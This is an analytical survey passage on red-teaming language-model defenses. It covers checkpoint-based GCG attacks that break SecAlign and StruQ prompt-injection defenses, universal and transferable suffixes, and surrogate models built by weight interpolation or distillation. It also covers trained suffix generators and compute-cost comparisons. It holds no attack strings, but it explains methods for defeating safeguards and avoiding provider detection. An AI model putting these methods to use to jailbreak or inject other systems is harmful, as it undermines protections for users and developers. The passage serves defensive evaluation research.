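Allowing several times as many steps from a cold start broke three more prompts on Llama-3, two more on Mistral and none on Qwen. Starting from checkpoints broke 38, 37 and 26 more than the longer cold start did. The uncertainty is considerable with 50 prompts, but the gap is much larger. On Llama-3, the 95% confidence intervals (using the Wilson method, as the researchers do) are about 6% to 24% for the cold start with the equal step limit and 76% to 94% for checkpoints.

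The gap also appears with target phrases other than "Hacked". In the SEP dataset, every prompt has its own injected instruction and target phrase. On 20 SEP prompts, Checkpoint-GCG succeeded on 80% against SecAlign on Llama-3, compared with 15% for a cold start with the same limit. The confidence intervals are wide, about 58% to 92% and 5% to 36%, but they don't overlap.

Both searches use the same optimizer, loss, prompts and step limit, so the difference in results must come from where the search on the finished model starts. Searching on weaker versions of the model first led to a suffix that a search run only on the finished model usually couldn't find within the same limit.

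The control has one flaw. The cold search also stops when its loss stays flat for 250 steps, so it may not use its full step budget. An attacker could use the leftover steps to search from new starting points. Yang and colleagues tried restarting from random strings, but with only 500 steps in total, and succeeded on 6% of prompts. The average budget of 3,077 steps would cover about six 500-step runs. If each run independently had a 6% chance of success, six runs would break about 31% of prompts, and fewer if some prompts are much harder than others. Restarts might therefore narrow the gap but would be very unlikely to close it.

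Other improvements to GCG also fell far short on Llama-3. Starting from a suffix that had worked on a different prompt, as in self-transfer, raised the 500-step success rate from 6% to 16%. Changing several tokens at a time, with the full checkpoint budget, also reached 16%. Checkpoints also helped BEAST, an optimizer that searches without gradients. It succeeded on none of 20 prompts when it attacked the finished model directly and on 80% when it went through the checkpoints.

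Cold starts only partly explain the near-zero rates in the original evaluation. Yang and colleagues found that the original code had optimized each suffix with one prompt template and tested it with another, which probably made the attack look weaker than it was. For StruQ on Mistral, Chen and colleagues had reported a GCG success rate of 15%, while the replication got 88% with the same 500 steps. Starting from checkpoints added only 12 more points. The starting point mattered far more for SecAlign on Llama-3, where the replication raised the rate only from 0% to 6%. When a defense looks strong, an evaluator should first check that the attack is running properly, which takes much less work than developing a better attack.

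There is less evidence on jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to refuse harmful requests and attacked it with five-token suffixes. Running the search through checkpoints raised the success rate from 56% to 68% by the refusal-phrase rule. The average score from StrongREJECT, a judge that rates from 0 to 1 how fully a response answers the harmful request, rose from 0.34 to 0.50. The cold search here had only 500 steps, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. The cold search's success rate was also high, which left less room for a better starting point to help.

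### One suffix for many prompts

A separate suffix for each prompt is of limited use in a real prompt injection, because the attacker controls a web page or document but usually doesn't know what the user will ask the model to do with it. Yang and colleagues therefore also searched for universal suffixes. At each checkpoint, they optimized a single suffix on 10 AlpacaFarm prompts, adding the prompts one at a time, and used the result to start the next checkpoint. They then tested the final suffix on the other 198 prompts without further optimization.

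On SecAlign-defended Llama-3, this suffix succeeded on 75.3% of the new prompts (95% interval about 69% to 81%). The cold-start suffixes succeeded on 0 of 198 (95% interval up to 1.9%), both with 500 steps per training prompt and with the full checkpoint budget. The cold searches had also failed on all 10 training prompts, so they hadn't found a working suffix at all, rather than finding one that failed to transfer. On Mistral and Qwen, the checkpoint suffixes succeeded on 89.9% and 78.3% of new prompts, compared with 3.0% and 3.5% for cold starts with the larger budget.

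The Llama-3 suffix was less reliable on prompts from SEP, where the injected instructions vary. It succeeded on 40% of 500 prompts. That would still be a serious weakness, because an attacker who plants the suffix in five documents has about a 92% chance that at least one attack works, if the outcomes are independent.

Longer suffixes did worse on new AlpacaFarm prompts. The success rate fell to 64.1% with 25 tokens and 45.5% with 30 tokens, although both suffixes worked on all 10 training prompts. Yang and colleagues suggest that the longer suffixes fit those prompts too closely. For jailbreaks, Liu and colleagues had found that longer suffixes did better on held-out requests, but they had optimized on 41 requests.

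### What the audit costs

A GCG step took about three seconds on an A100, a data-center GPU, with or without checkpoints, so an ordinary 500-step search takes 25 minutes. With 102 checkpoints, the setting used for the Llama-3 results, the search averages 3,077 steps, or about 2.6 hours per prompt. For 50 prompts, that is roughly 128 GPU-hours, compared with 21 for the ordinary search, assuming one GPU per search. Using 64 checkpoints would reduce the total to about 85 GPU-hours.

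Yang and colleagues call the compute comparable to standard evaluations, which is generous for a search that takes six times as long as the usual one. The compute is spread unevenly around the average, though, and almost half of the successful attacks needed fewer than 1,000 steps. The audit also requires storage for the checkpoints, and it can easily use more compute than the defense itself, since Chen and colleagues report about 8 GPU-hours for SecAlign's preference training on Llama-7B. A developer that trains its own models still has the resources to run the audit.

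The audit also gives the developer suffixes to train on. In a small experiment, Yang and colleagues added suffixes from the audit to 30 training examples and fine-tuned SecAlign-defended Llama-3 again. Checkpoint-GCG's success rate on 20 other prompts fell from 100% to 50%. Training on suffixes from cold searches reduced it only to 85%, and training on the injected instruction without a suffix reduced it to 95%. The training and the attack used the same injected instruction, so the improvement may be specific to this test.

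### Attackers who have no checkpoints

This search needs checkpoints from a defense's training, and developers rarely publish them. That is a fair reason not to treat 88% as a forecast of what attackers will achieve. The weakness is still real, because the checkpoints are needed only to find the suffix. Anyone who has the finished suffix can use it without them by pasting it into a document.

Yang and colleagues also found a way to do without them when the weights of both the undefended and the defended model are public. They built intermediate models by mixing the two sets of weights:

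$$\theta(\lambda) = (1 - \lambda)\,\theta_0 + \lambda\,\theta_C$$

The mixture is the undefended model θ₀ at λ = 0 and the defended model θ_C at λ = 1. Attacking 51 such mixtures in order succeeded on 90% of 20 prompts (95% interval 69.9% to 97.2%) against SecAlign on Llama-3. It took 1,205 steps on average, or about an hour per prompt, which is no more than the search through real checkpoints needed. The 90% can't be taken as an improvement on the main result of 88%, because the smaller sample may have been easier. With the same setting, the search through real checkpoints succeeded on 100% of a sample of 20 prompts and 88% of a sample of 50.

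Mixing is especially simple for SecAlign because its training changes only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original model. Scaling the adapter up from zero produces every mixture. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), which describes an improved version of the defense, presents this as a convenience for users who want to trade some security for performance. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the average attack success rate over six benchmarks fell as the adapter's strength increased. A continuation attack needs this kind of gradual change. It also needs the two end points, which are easy to obtain for the smaller version. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues offer it for download in *Meta-SecAlign-8B* as an adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights Meta has also released.

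Some open models are released without the version from before their safety training. An attacker then can't mix weights but could still create weaker versions by fine-tuning, as Wang and colleagues did. Neither method works on a closed model, which outsiders can use only through a company's interface. OpenAI, for example, has trained GPT-4o mini and its GPT-5 models to rank instructions by their source, a defense with the same aim as StruQ and SecAlign. Outsiders have neither the earlier nor the final weights of these models, so an attacker would have to search using only the model's outputs or find a suffix on another model and hope that it transfers, as some of these suffixes did to Meta-SecAlign-8B.

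The interpolation result is therefore weak evidence of how hard it is for outsiders to break a closed model. The company has the checkpoints and could run the full audit, but outsiders couldn't verify the result without access to the weights. Even if the audit succeeded on most prompts, it would not measure how many queries an outsider would need to find a working suffix.

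## Carrying an attack from one model to another

An attacker who can't search on the target can search on a surrogate model, a different model whose weights are available, and then use the result on the target. The simplest way is to send the finished suffix to the target unchanged, which takes a single query. An attacker who also has the target's weights can use the suffix as a warm start and continue the search for a few more steps. An attacker can also train a language model to write suffixes, which takes a lot of computation once and very little for each new request.

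### From one defended Llama to another

Yang and colleagues tried both the unchanged suffix and the warm start on Meta-SecAlign-8B, which is Llama-3.1-8B with the improved version of SecAlign. Their surrogate was Llama-3-8B, which they had defended using the original SecAlign code. The search through the surrogate's checkpoints had produced a universal suffix that worked on 75.3% of new prompts on the surrogate. They tried this suffix on Meta-SecAlign-8B, along with the universal suffixes from two cold searches on the surrogate. They then continued each search on Meta-SecAlign-8B with ten training prompts and tested the result on 198 others. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

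| Search on the surrogate | ASR on the target, suffix unchanged | Further steps on the target | ASR after those steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start, 500 steps per training prompt | 0% (0 to 1.9) | 5,000 | 0% (0 to 1.9) |
| Cold start, same budget as the checkpoint search | 0% (0 to 1.9) | 5,000 | 0% (0 to 1.9) |
| Through checkpoints | 63.9% (57.2 to 70.2) | 5 | 78.3% (72.0 to 83.4) |

The checkpoint suffix lost only about 11 points when it was moved to the new model, and five more steps made up the loss. At about three seconds per step for each prompt, they take at most two and a half minutes. This excludes the search on the surrogate, which takes thousands of steps.

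The zeros in the second column are weak evidence about transfer, because the cold-start suffixes hadn't worked on the surrogate either. The 5,000 further steps are more informative. They amount to an ordinary GCG attack on Meta-SecAlign-8B, with 500 steps for each training prompt, and the attack broke none of the ten. An evaluator who stopped there would have called the model robust, although five steps were enough to turn an existing suffix for a related model into one that breaks most prompts.

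Suffixes from two other model families, SecAlign-defended Mistral and Qwen, worked on most new prompts to their own models but on 0% of prompts to Meta-SecAlign-8B. Tokenization is probably one reason. Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 tokenize text the same way, but Mistral and Qwen use their own vocabularies, so a suffix that GCG tuned token by token on Mistral becomes a different token sequence in a Llama model.

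The 63.9% success rate is also specific to the instruction to print "Hacked". It would probably fall if the instructions varied, as the same suffix's rate did on the surrogate.

Even so, the result removes much of the protection a developer gets from keeping its checkpoints private. SecAlign's code and training data are public, so an attacker can train a related open model with SecAlign, save every checkpoint, and run the search on those instead. That training would add only a few GPU-hours.

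### From a small Qwen to a larger one

Transfer worked much less well when the surrogate was far smaller than the target and a generation older. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) ran GCG on an open model and sent the suffixes to Qwen3-8B, which they treated as closed. They name Tulu3-8B-DPO as the surrogate when describing the setup, but name Qwen2.5-0.5B in the results and all the captions, so they almost certainly used the latter.

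The suffixes succeeded on 15% of 200 HarmBench requests and 6% of 100 JailbreakBench requests. On the surrogate itself, GCG had succeeded on 99% and 98%, respectively. The success rate on Qwen3-8B rose during the first few steps of the search and then leveled off. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that the quality of the suffix and the robustness of the target limit the success rate, and that more computation would not raise that limit.

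Ten steps are too few to support that conclusion. At 128 candidates per step, the search scored at most 1,280 candidates, or 0.5% of the 256,000 in a standard GCG run. Each step replaces one token, so at least half of the 20-token suffix was still exclamation marks when the search ended.

The plateau may also come from the stopping rule, which ends a search as soon as the model complies. The small Qwen complied with nearly every request within ten steps. If the transfer test used the same rule, most suffixes stopped changing by then, so the curve had to flatten however robust Qwen3-8B was. A better test would keep lowering the loss after the surrogate complies, or search on several surrogates at once.

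The 15% could also be too high as a measure of transfer, because Qwen3-8B may answer some of these requests without a working suffix. The successes on HarmBench were concentrated in cybercrime and misinformation, as one would expect if a few kinds of request were easy to begin with.

### When attacks fail to transfer

Zou and colleagues called GCG attacks "transferable" in their paper's title because suffixes they found on open models also worked on some commercial chatbots. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy tried GCG suffixes across 13 open models and found that transfer was unreliable. Models trained with preference optimization, the kind of training behind SecAlign, were very hard to jailbreak even when GCG searched on them directly. Some of the transfer failures may therefore be due to a weak search, as with the cold-start suffixes above,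 rather than to anything that prevents attacks from transferring between models.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) optimized images against more than 40 open models that accept both images and text. The images reliably jailbroke the models they were optimized on, so a weak search can't explain why they almost never worked on other models, even ones that shared a vision component or a language model with the original. Transfer partly succeeded only between near-copies, such as two checkpoints of one model or two models with the same starting point and slightly different training data. Optimizing against a larger group of models that were all very similar to the target improved transfer considerably.

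Both the Llama result and the image result suggest that transfer depends on how similar the models are. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this idea on 20 open text models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten responses to each prompt from every model. The StrongREJECT judge gave each response a score *J* between 0 and 1.

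They defined the strength of a jailbreak on a model as its average score over the ten responses, and its success as the highest score:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} J(r_j), \qquad \delta = \max_j J(r_j)$$

A jailbreak counted as successful on the target if δ was at least 0.5, so a single harmful response out of ten was enough.

To compare two models, they ran 10,000 harmless prompts through both and recorded the activations at a layer 80% of the way through each model. They then listed the 100 nearest neighbors of every prompt, meaning the other prompts with the most similar activations. If *G* and *G′* are the sets of all such neighbor pairs in the two models, the similarity is

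$$m = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

If 50 of each prompt's 100 neighbors are the same in both models, the similarity is 50/150, or one third. The prompts are harmless, so the measure doesn't depend on how the models refuse.

For each of the 190 pairs of models, the researchers examined how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. The predictions were always good for highly similar pairs, but they were also good for some dissimilar pairs, so similarity seems to be sufficient for this kind of transfer but not necessary. The relationship between similarity and prediction quality was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

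AUROC, the measure of prediction, is the probability that a jailbreak that works on the target was stronger on the source than one that doesn't. It depends on how the jailbreaks rank, not on how many succeed. If only 1% of jailbreaks worked on the target and they were the strongest 1% on the source, the AUROC would be perfect, but an attacker who sent a randomly chosen jailbreak would nearly always fail. The prompts also came from a fixed benchmark that includes role-plays, encodings and translations, which may carry over more easily than a suffix that GCG fitted to one model's tokens.

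Angell and colleagues then made models more similar on purpose. They trained a surrogate on a target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, so that it would imitate a model from another family, for instance a Qwen model imitating a Llama model. They mixed in some harmful requests with the surrogate's own refusals so that it would keep refusing. This training, called distillation, made the models more similar and made jailbreaks transfer better, including those found by a white-box search on the distilled surrogate. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the surrogate themselves. It still doesn't prove that similar activations cause the better transfer, since distillation also teaches the surrogate the target's style and typical phrasing.

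The method needs no harmful answers from the target, which matters more to an attacker than why it works. A company watching for jailbreak attempts would see only ordinary questions until the attacker sent the finished attack.

A surrogate is easiest to find when the target is a fine-tuned version of a public model, as many companies' chatbots are. *One Leak Away* (2025) examined models derived from Llama-2-7B-chat. It trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to predict from the public model alone whether a jailbreak would transfer to a derivative. When the probe read layers from about the 15th onward, it was right about 75% of the time or more on a derivative it had not seen in training. That accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how many of the jailbreaks transferred. If 75% did, always predicting success would also be right 75% of the time. The probe is still useful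 to an attacker because it can help choose among candidate prompts before any reach the target.

### Training a model to write suffixes

A search produces a suffix for one request or one set of requests. A trained generator takes a new request as input and writes a suffix for it, so most of the effort moves from the marginal cost of each request to the fixed cost of training. If training costs *F*, each suffix costs *m*, and the attacker has *n* requests, the average cost per request is

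$$\frac{F}{n} + m$$

AmpleGCG, an early generator from 2024, learned from suffixes that GCG had found, so its developers first had to run GCG on hundreds of requests. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities*, introduced ADV-LLM, a generator that learns from its own successes. It begins as a copy of the target and starts every suffix with a short handwritten text. For each training request, it proposes 256 one-token continuations, keeps the eight that make the target most likely to open with an agreeing phrase, and repeats this up to a length of 40 tokens. The researchers fine-tune the generator on the suffixes that stop the target from refusing, and repeat the whole process for five rounds in total. They make the sampling less random in each round so that the generator concentrates on what has worked.

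The paper lists the time to craft a suffix as "few seconds", compared with more than five hours for GCG. The few seconds cover only running the trained generator. Training it took about a day and a half on eight A100s, or 288 GPU-hours, though a separate figure of up to two days would bring this to as much as 384. Dividing 288 GPU-hours evenly among requests gives about 29 GPU-hours each for ten requests, 33 GPU-minutes each for the 520 requests in AdvBench, and less than two GPU-minutes each for 10,000 requests.

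When the generator becomes worthwhile depends on how long the search it replaces would take. Sun and colleagues elsewhere estimate that 1,000 GCG steps take about two hours on their hardware, and at that rate the training pays for itself after 144 requests. At the 25 minutes that a 500-step search took in the SecAlign audit, it would take about 690. (The same estimate of two hours puts AmpleGCG's data collection alone at 636 GPU-hours, so ADV-LLM did make training cheaper.)

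The main tests of ADV-LLM use the same 520 requests it was trained on, so they don't show how well it works on new ones. With one attempt per request and GPT-4 as judge, the generator succeeded on 69% of those requests against Llama-3-8B and 54% against Llama-2. On 100 requests from a different set, the rates fell to 24% and 10%. With 50 suffixes for each of these new requests, they rose to 98% and 60%. A generator trained this way can work on new requests, but it often needs many attempts, which an attacker can make quickly on a private copy of the model and less easily through a company's service.

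The best-known transfer results are for OpenAI's models of the time. When allowed 50 attempts per request, the generator trained on Llama-3 succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 49% to GPT-4 Turbo. With one attempt, it succeeded on 27% and 10%. The requests were again those used in training.

Some of this transfer may come from the handwritten text. In a smaller test, the researchers tried suffixes developed on Llama-2 on GPT-3.5, with one attempt at each of 50 requests. GCG's suffixes succeeded on 4% of requests, ADV-LLM's on 88%, and those of Andriushchenko and colleagues, which sit inside a long handwritten prompt, on 98%. Both attacks that transferred well contain plain English instructions, which any model trained on English can follow, whereas GCG's gibberish depends on the quirks of one model. The comparison doesn't separate the handwritten part from the learned part, so it can't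 show how much the training contributed.

*GASP* (Basani and Zhang, 2024) avoids transfer by training its suffix generator on the target itself, using only the target's text output. An uncensored model first writes more than 11,000 suffixes for the AdvBench requests, and the generator learns to imitate those written for three quarters of the requests. For each of the remaining 130 or so requests, the generator proposes 20 to 25 suffixes. Sending all of them to the target would be slow, so the program tries two and fits a statistical model that predicts how well the others would do from their similarity to those already tried. It uses these predictions to choose about four more. A judge scores the target's responses, and the generator learns to prefer the suffixes that scored best. The program repeats this selection for each new request, so each attempt still takes a handful of queries.

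Attacking GPT-4o reportedly cost $2.31 and succeeded on 47% of requests, with ten attempts per request. Attacking Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $4.41 and succeeded on 59%. The GPT-4o cost is about $7.60 per million tokens, which is in the range OpenAI charged for the model, so it evidently excludes the cost of the A100s that ran the generator.

The $2.31 bill may also leave out the training queries. If the program made six queries for each of the 130 requests in all 15 rounds of fine-tuning, training alone would take about 11,700 queries, but the bill covers only 1,723. Either the rounds were much smaller than that or the bill covers only the attacks on the test requests. This matters because an attacker who does the one-time training on a closed model must send queries that its provider can see and block, while the provider can't see training on a surrogate.

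GASP's success rates also depend heavily on the judge. Against Llama-3-8B with ten attempts, it scored 71% by its own judge, 34% by StrongREJECT and 1% by the phrase rule. Basani and Zhang attribute the 1% to warnings in otherwise harmful answers, which the phrase rule counts as refusals. GASP's own judge also guided the generator's training, so the 71% partly measures how well the generator learned to satisfy that judge, which makes the 34% safer to rely on.

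### How public models change the price

An estimate of the effort needed to break one model usually assumes that the attacker starts from nothing. On that assumption, Meta-SecAlign-8B looks hard to break, since 5,000 GCG steps (more than four hours on one GPU at three seconds each) failed on every training prompt. An attacker who has the suffix from the related Llama-3 model needs one query per prompt and succeeds on about two thirds of them. In the formula above, somebody else has already done the work that *F* measures, and *m* is close to zero.

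Meta-SecAlign-8B is the same model in both cases, so the effort needed to attack it can't depend on the model alone. It also depends on which related models are public, what attacks people have published for them, and whether the defense's code is available to train another. This effort can fall after release even if the model doesn't change. A closed model is better protected because outsiders may not know which models are most closely related to it, but they can make a related model by distilling its ordinary answers. That requires collecting the answers and training the surrogate, which one attacker can do once on behalf of many.

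## How success rises with attack compute

An attack success rate describes an attack at a single amount of compute. If an evaluator records success after every step, the results form a curve that shows how much an attacker gains by continuing. Comparing the curves of different attacks requires a common unit. Several research groups use the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is a single addition or multiplication.

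### Counting the operations

For each token it processes, a model multiplies every parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. A forward pass over *L* tokens in a model with *N* parameters therefore takes about

$$C_{\text{fwd}} \approx 2NL$$

A forward pass takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, and a backward pass takes about twice as many. For 100 tokens and 8 billion parameters, the forward pass takes 1.6 trillion FLOPs (1.6 TFLOPs).

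Ehghaghi and colleagues use this rule to compare three attacks. The simplest, JailBroken, puts the request into a handwritten template, chosen at random from eight types, and draws again if the model refuses. Each attempt costs one response from the target and one verdict from the judge, which is also a language model. PAIR adds a pass through the attacker model that rewrites the prompt. GCG adds a search, so one step costs

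$$c_{\text{GCG}} = (128 + 3)\cdot 2N L_{\text{opt}} + 2N L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J$$

The search scores 128 candidate suffixes per step, and the 3 accounts for computing the gradient. *L*ₒₚₜ is the length of the request plus the suffix, and *L*gₑₙ is the length of the response. *N*ⱼ and *L*ⱼ are the judge's parameter count and input length.

### Turning a success rate into a curve

A risk-compute curve plots the share of requests broken within λ steps against the average compute per request up to that point, which is

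$$\bar{C}(\lambda) = \frac{m_1 c_1 + m_2 c_2 + \dots + m_\lambda c_\lambda}{m_1}$$

where *m*ₜ is the number of requests still unbroken when step *t* begins and *c*ₜ is the cost of that step for one request. A broken request costs nothing more. Suppose each step costs 10 TFLOPs and an attack breaks 30 of 100 requests on the first step and 30 more on the second. After one step, the risk is 30% and the average compute is 10 TFLOPs. The second step runs on only 70 requests, so it adds 7 TFLOPs to the average and raises the risk to 60%.

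Ehghaghi and colleagues summarize each curve with two numbers. One is compute to 50% risk, the average compute per request at the smallest tested budget where the attack succeeds on at least half the requests. In the example, it is 17 TFLOPs. If no tested budget reaches that rate, they list the value as infinite. The compute per successful jailbreak is higher in the example, about 28 TFLOPs, because the attacker used 1,700 TFLOPs in total and got 60 answers.

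Average efficiency is the area under the curve divided by the compute at its right-hand end. It is useful when an attack never reaches 50%. The printed formula gives an average risk between 0 and 1, but the results appear in risk per TFLOP, so the researchers presumably divided by compute a second time.

### Results for ten models

The study covers ten open models, one of them only as the target of the transfer test. The researchers attacked the other nine directly, using 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench. They allowed at most ten steps per request and used ten random seeds. The table gives the HarmBench results for GCG and the templates.

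| Model | GCG, TFLOPs to 50% risk | GCG, ASR | Templates, TFLOPs to 50% risk | Templates, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base model | 59.3 | 100% | 9.2 | 100% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | not reached | 31% | 52.4 | 50% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference optimization | 521.2 | 52% | 40.9 | 67% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 54% | 25.7 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
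| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached | 36% | 21.2 | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 | 67% | 24.5 | 83% |

Tulu 3's developers published the model after each stage of training, so its robustness can be compared across stages. It was most robust after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, and the later stages made it easier to break. A developer who tested only the final version would have missed this. PAIR's success rate also rose, from 42% after supervised fine-tuning to 79% at the end. Neither PAIR nor GCG broke half the requests to the fine-tuned model, but average efficiency still distinguishes the two attacks, because PAIR's was seven times as high as GCG's.

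SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B that its developers trained further for safety. The extra training raised the compute PAIR needed from 31.3 to 44.8 TFLOPs and cut its success rate from 98% to 75%. It barely affected the template attacks, and it made GCG much more successful. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that SafeRL's training used attacks in ordinary language, which GCG's suffixes don't resemble. That could explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why it made the model so much less robust to it.

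The compute needed for an attack also depended on the kind of request. For SafeRL under template attack, reaching 50% risk on HarmBench took about five times as much compute for harassment, the most protected category, as for cybercrime, the least protected. On JailbreakBench, the difference between the most and least protected categories was about threefold. Both figures come from one model and one attack, so they are weak evidence of how much protection varies by category in other models.

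The researchers also conclude that a larger model is much better protected against GCG than against templates. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold for GCG and only 2.8-fold for templates. Most of that contrast comes from the judge, which has 8 billion parameters and reads far more text than the target writes. At the average lengths in the paper, the judge accounts for about 99% of the compute of a template attempt on the 0.5B model and 90% on the 7B model, so an attempt on the larger model uses only about 10% more compute. Most of the 2.8-fold rise must therefore come from needing about two and a half times as many attempts.

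By the same calculation, GCG's compute rises 20-fold because each step on the larger model takes nearly five times as much compute and the attack needs about four times as many steps. Without the judge, compute would rise roughly 60-fold for GCG and 35-fold for templates. Size does seem to protect more against GCG, whose success rate fell from 99% to 73%, while that of the templates fell only to 94%. But the difference is far smaller than the 20-fold and 2.8-fold rises suggest.

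An attacker may need a judge model to know when to stop. But the evaluator chooses that model's size, and a person who reads the answers doesn't need a judge model.

### Absolute values that don't reconcile

The table's absolute compute figures don't follow from the stated method. Ehghaghi and colleagues say the request and suffix together average 80 to 120 tokens. At 100 tokens, a forward pass through an 8-billion-parameter model takes 1.6 TFLOPs. The candidates and gradient in one GCG step take the equivalent of 131 passes, or about 210 TFLOPs, and the response and judge bring the total to about 246 TFLOPs. The table gives an average of 59.3 TFLOPs for breaking half the requests to the Tulu 3 base model, which is less than a quarter of the compute for one step.

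The GCG average could be lower than the compute for a full step because the first query may use the initial suffix with no search. That would not explain the template figure, which is also too low, because templates involve no search. By the formula, one template attempt on the same model takes about 36 TFLOPs, but the table lists 9.2.

Both published values are about a quarter of what the formula gives, which suggests a single cause. English text averages roughly four characters per token, so the paper may list lengths in characters while the calculation used tokens. The judge's input fits this explanation because it should be well short of the 1,800 to 2,200 tokens the researchers report. They cut the request to 1,000 characters and the response to 1,500, together about 625 tokens, and the judge's instructions add a few hundred more. With all the lengths divided by four, the formula gives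 about 61 TFLOPs for a GCG step and 9 for a template attempt, close to the published values.

The paper's appendix doesn't settle the question, so the absolute values can't be relied on as measures of attack compute. If the same factor applies to every value, comparisons between models and attacks still hold.

GCG took 3 to 10 GPU-hours for a run of 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. The other two attacks took less than 20 seconds per request. Breaking any of these models took too little compute to deter anyone.

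PAIR's success rates are probably too high because the judge receives the rewritten prompt instead of the original request, so it can't check whether the answer still serves the attacker's goal. In one of the paper's examples, PAIR starts with a request for help with illegal downloads and, after ten steps, ends with a question about sharing open-source software. The target gives ordinary advice, but the judge marks the response unsafe.

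### What ten steps can't predict

GCG usually runs for 500 steps, but this study ran it for 10. In LeVi and colleagues' test on Llama-2, successful searches that started from exclamation marks took a median of 185 steps. "Not reached" in the table therefore means only that GCG had broken fewer than half the requests after 10 steps, which is early in a typical search.

The beginning of a curve also says little about where it will end. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, ran four types of attack on several model families and fitted each one's success against FLOPs with a saturating exponential. A simple curve of this kind is

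$$R(C) = R_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-C/C_0}\right)$$

where *R*ₘₐₓ is the ceiling and *C*₀ sets how quickly the attack approaches it. While *C* is much smaller than *C*₀, the curve is nearly a straight line with slope *R*ₘₐₓ/*C*₀, so a short test measures only that ratio. Suppose one model has a ceiling of 40% and a *C*₀ of 50 steps, and another has a ceiling of 80% and a *C*₀ of 105. After ten steps, the attack has broken about 7% of requests to each. After 500, it has broken 40% of requests to one and 79% to the other. Ten-step results can show which models are easy to break quickly, but not which would withstand an ordinary GCG run.

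### Attack compute against training compute

A developer can respond by training the model on successful attacks, which also takes compute. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harder the next attack becomes. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured the compute used for both training and attacks, mostly with classifiers, which sort text into two classes. An attack on a classifier succeeds when it changes a correct label to a wrong one, so the researchers didn't have to judge written answers. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion.

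Attack success rose smoothly as GCG ran for longer, for every model size, both before and after training against attacks. Model size had a much less regular effect and was an unreliable defense on its own. On film review classification, GCG succeeded on nearly all examples against the smallest Pythia model and fewer than 20% against the largest. But on spam detection, a model with more than 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to fool.

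In each round of that training, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 of the resulting texts to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. Five rounds cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%. On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of the model's pretraining compute had succeeded half the time. After defensive training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

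To compare the two sides, they calculated how much attack compute *A* it takes to reach a 2% success rate after the defender has used compute *D* on this training. On logarithmic axes the results lay roughly on straight lines, which means that

$$A \propto D^{s}$$

with *s* as the slope. For every model size, *s* was below 1. If it were 0.5, for instance, doubling the training would force the attacker to use only 41% more compute. When both sides double their compute, the attacker therefore gains.

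Larger models took more compute to attack for a given amount of defensive training. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it. This extrapolates beyond the sizes they tested. The lines also compare training done once for all users with the compute for attacking a single example. The defender might therefore do better than the slope implies if attackers must run thousands of separate searches, and worse if they can reuse a single suffix.

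The training also protected mainly against attacks of the same form. Models trained against suffixes also resisted a weaker suffix attack, and larger ones resisted attacks fairly well when the adversarial text came slightly before the end of the prompt. The training did not reliably protect any model when the text came at the beginning.

Howe and colleagues also found an error in their FLOP-counting code and corrected the Pythia compute axes by hand. An error that multiplies every value by the same factor does not change the slope on logarithmic axes, but it moves the point at which attack takes more compute than defense.

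### Comparing attacks by FLOPs

Attacks that search in different ways can also be compared by FLOPs, but the published rankings disagree. Wang and colleagues found that attacks written by a language model in ordinary language generally used compute more efficiently than token searches such as GCG. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) had earlier found the opposite in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*.

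They compared five attacks on ten models by total FLOPs and required every prompt to pass a filter for unnatural text. The filter uses a table of how often each token follows another in a trillion tokens of ordinary text and code. For a window of eight tokens, it computes the perplexity

$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

which is high when the text contains unusual pairs. The researchers set the limit at 38,276 so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass. This is a lenient limit. If each of the 32,000 tokens in the Llama-2 vocabulary were equally likely to come next, the perplexity would be 32,000.

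The filter still blocked the standard versions of GCG and random search almost completely, so the researchers changed both attacks to consider only suffixes that pass it. Random search with the handwritten prompt from Andriushchenko and colleagues then succeeded on 82% of requests on average, compared with 89% without the filter. GCG reached 24%, AutoDAN 19%, PAIR 13% and BEAST 10%. Random search also needed the least compute.

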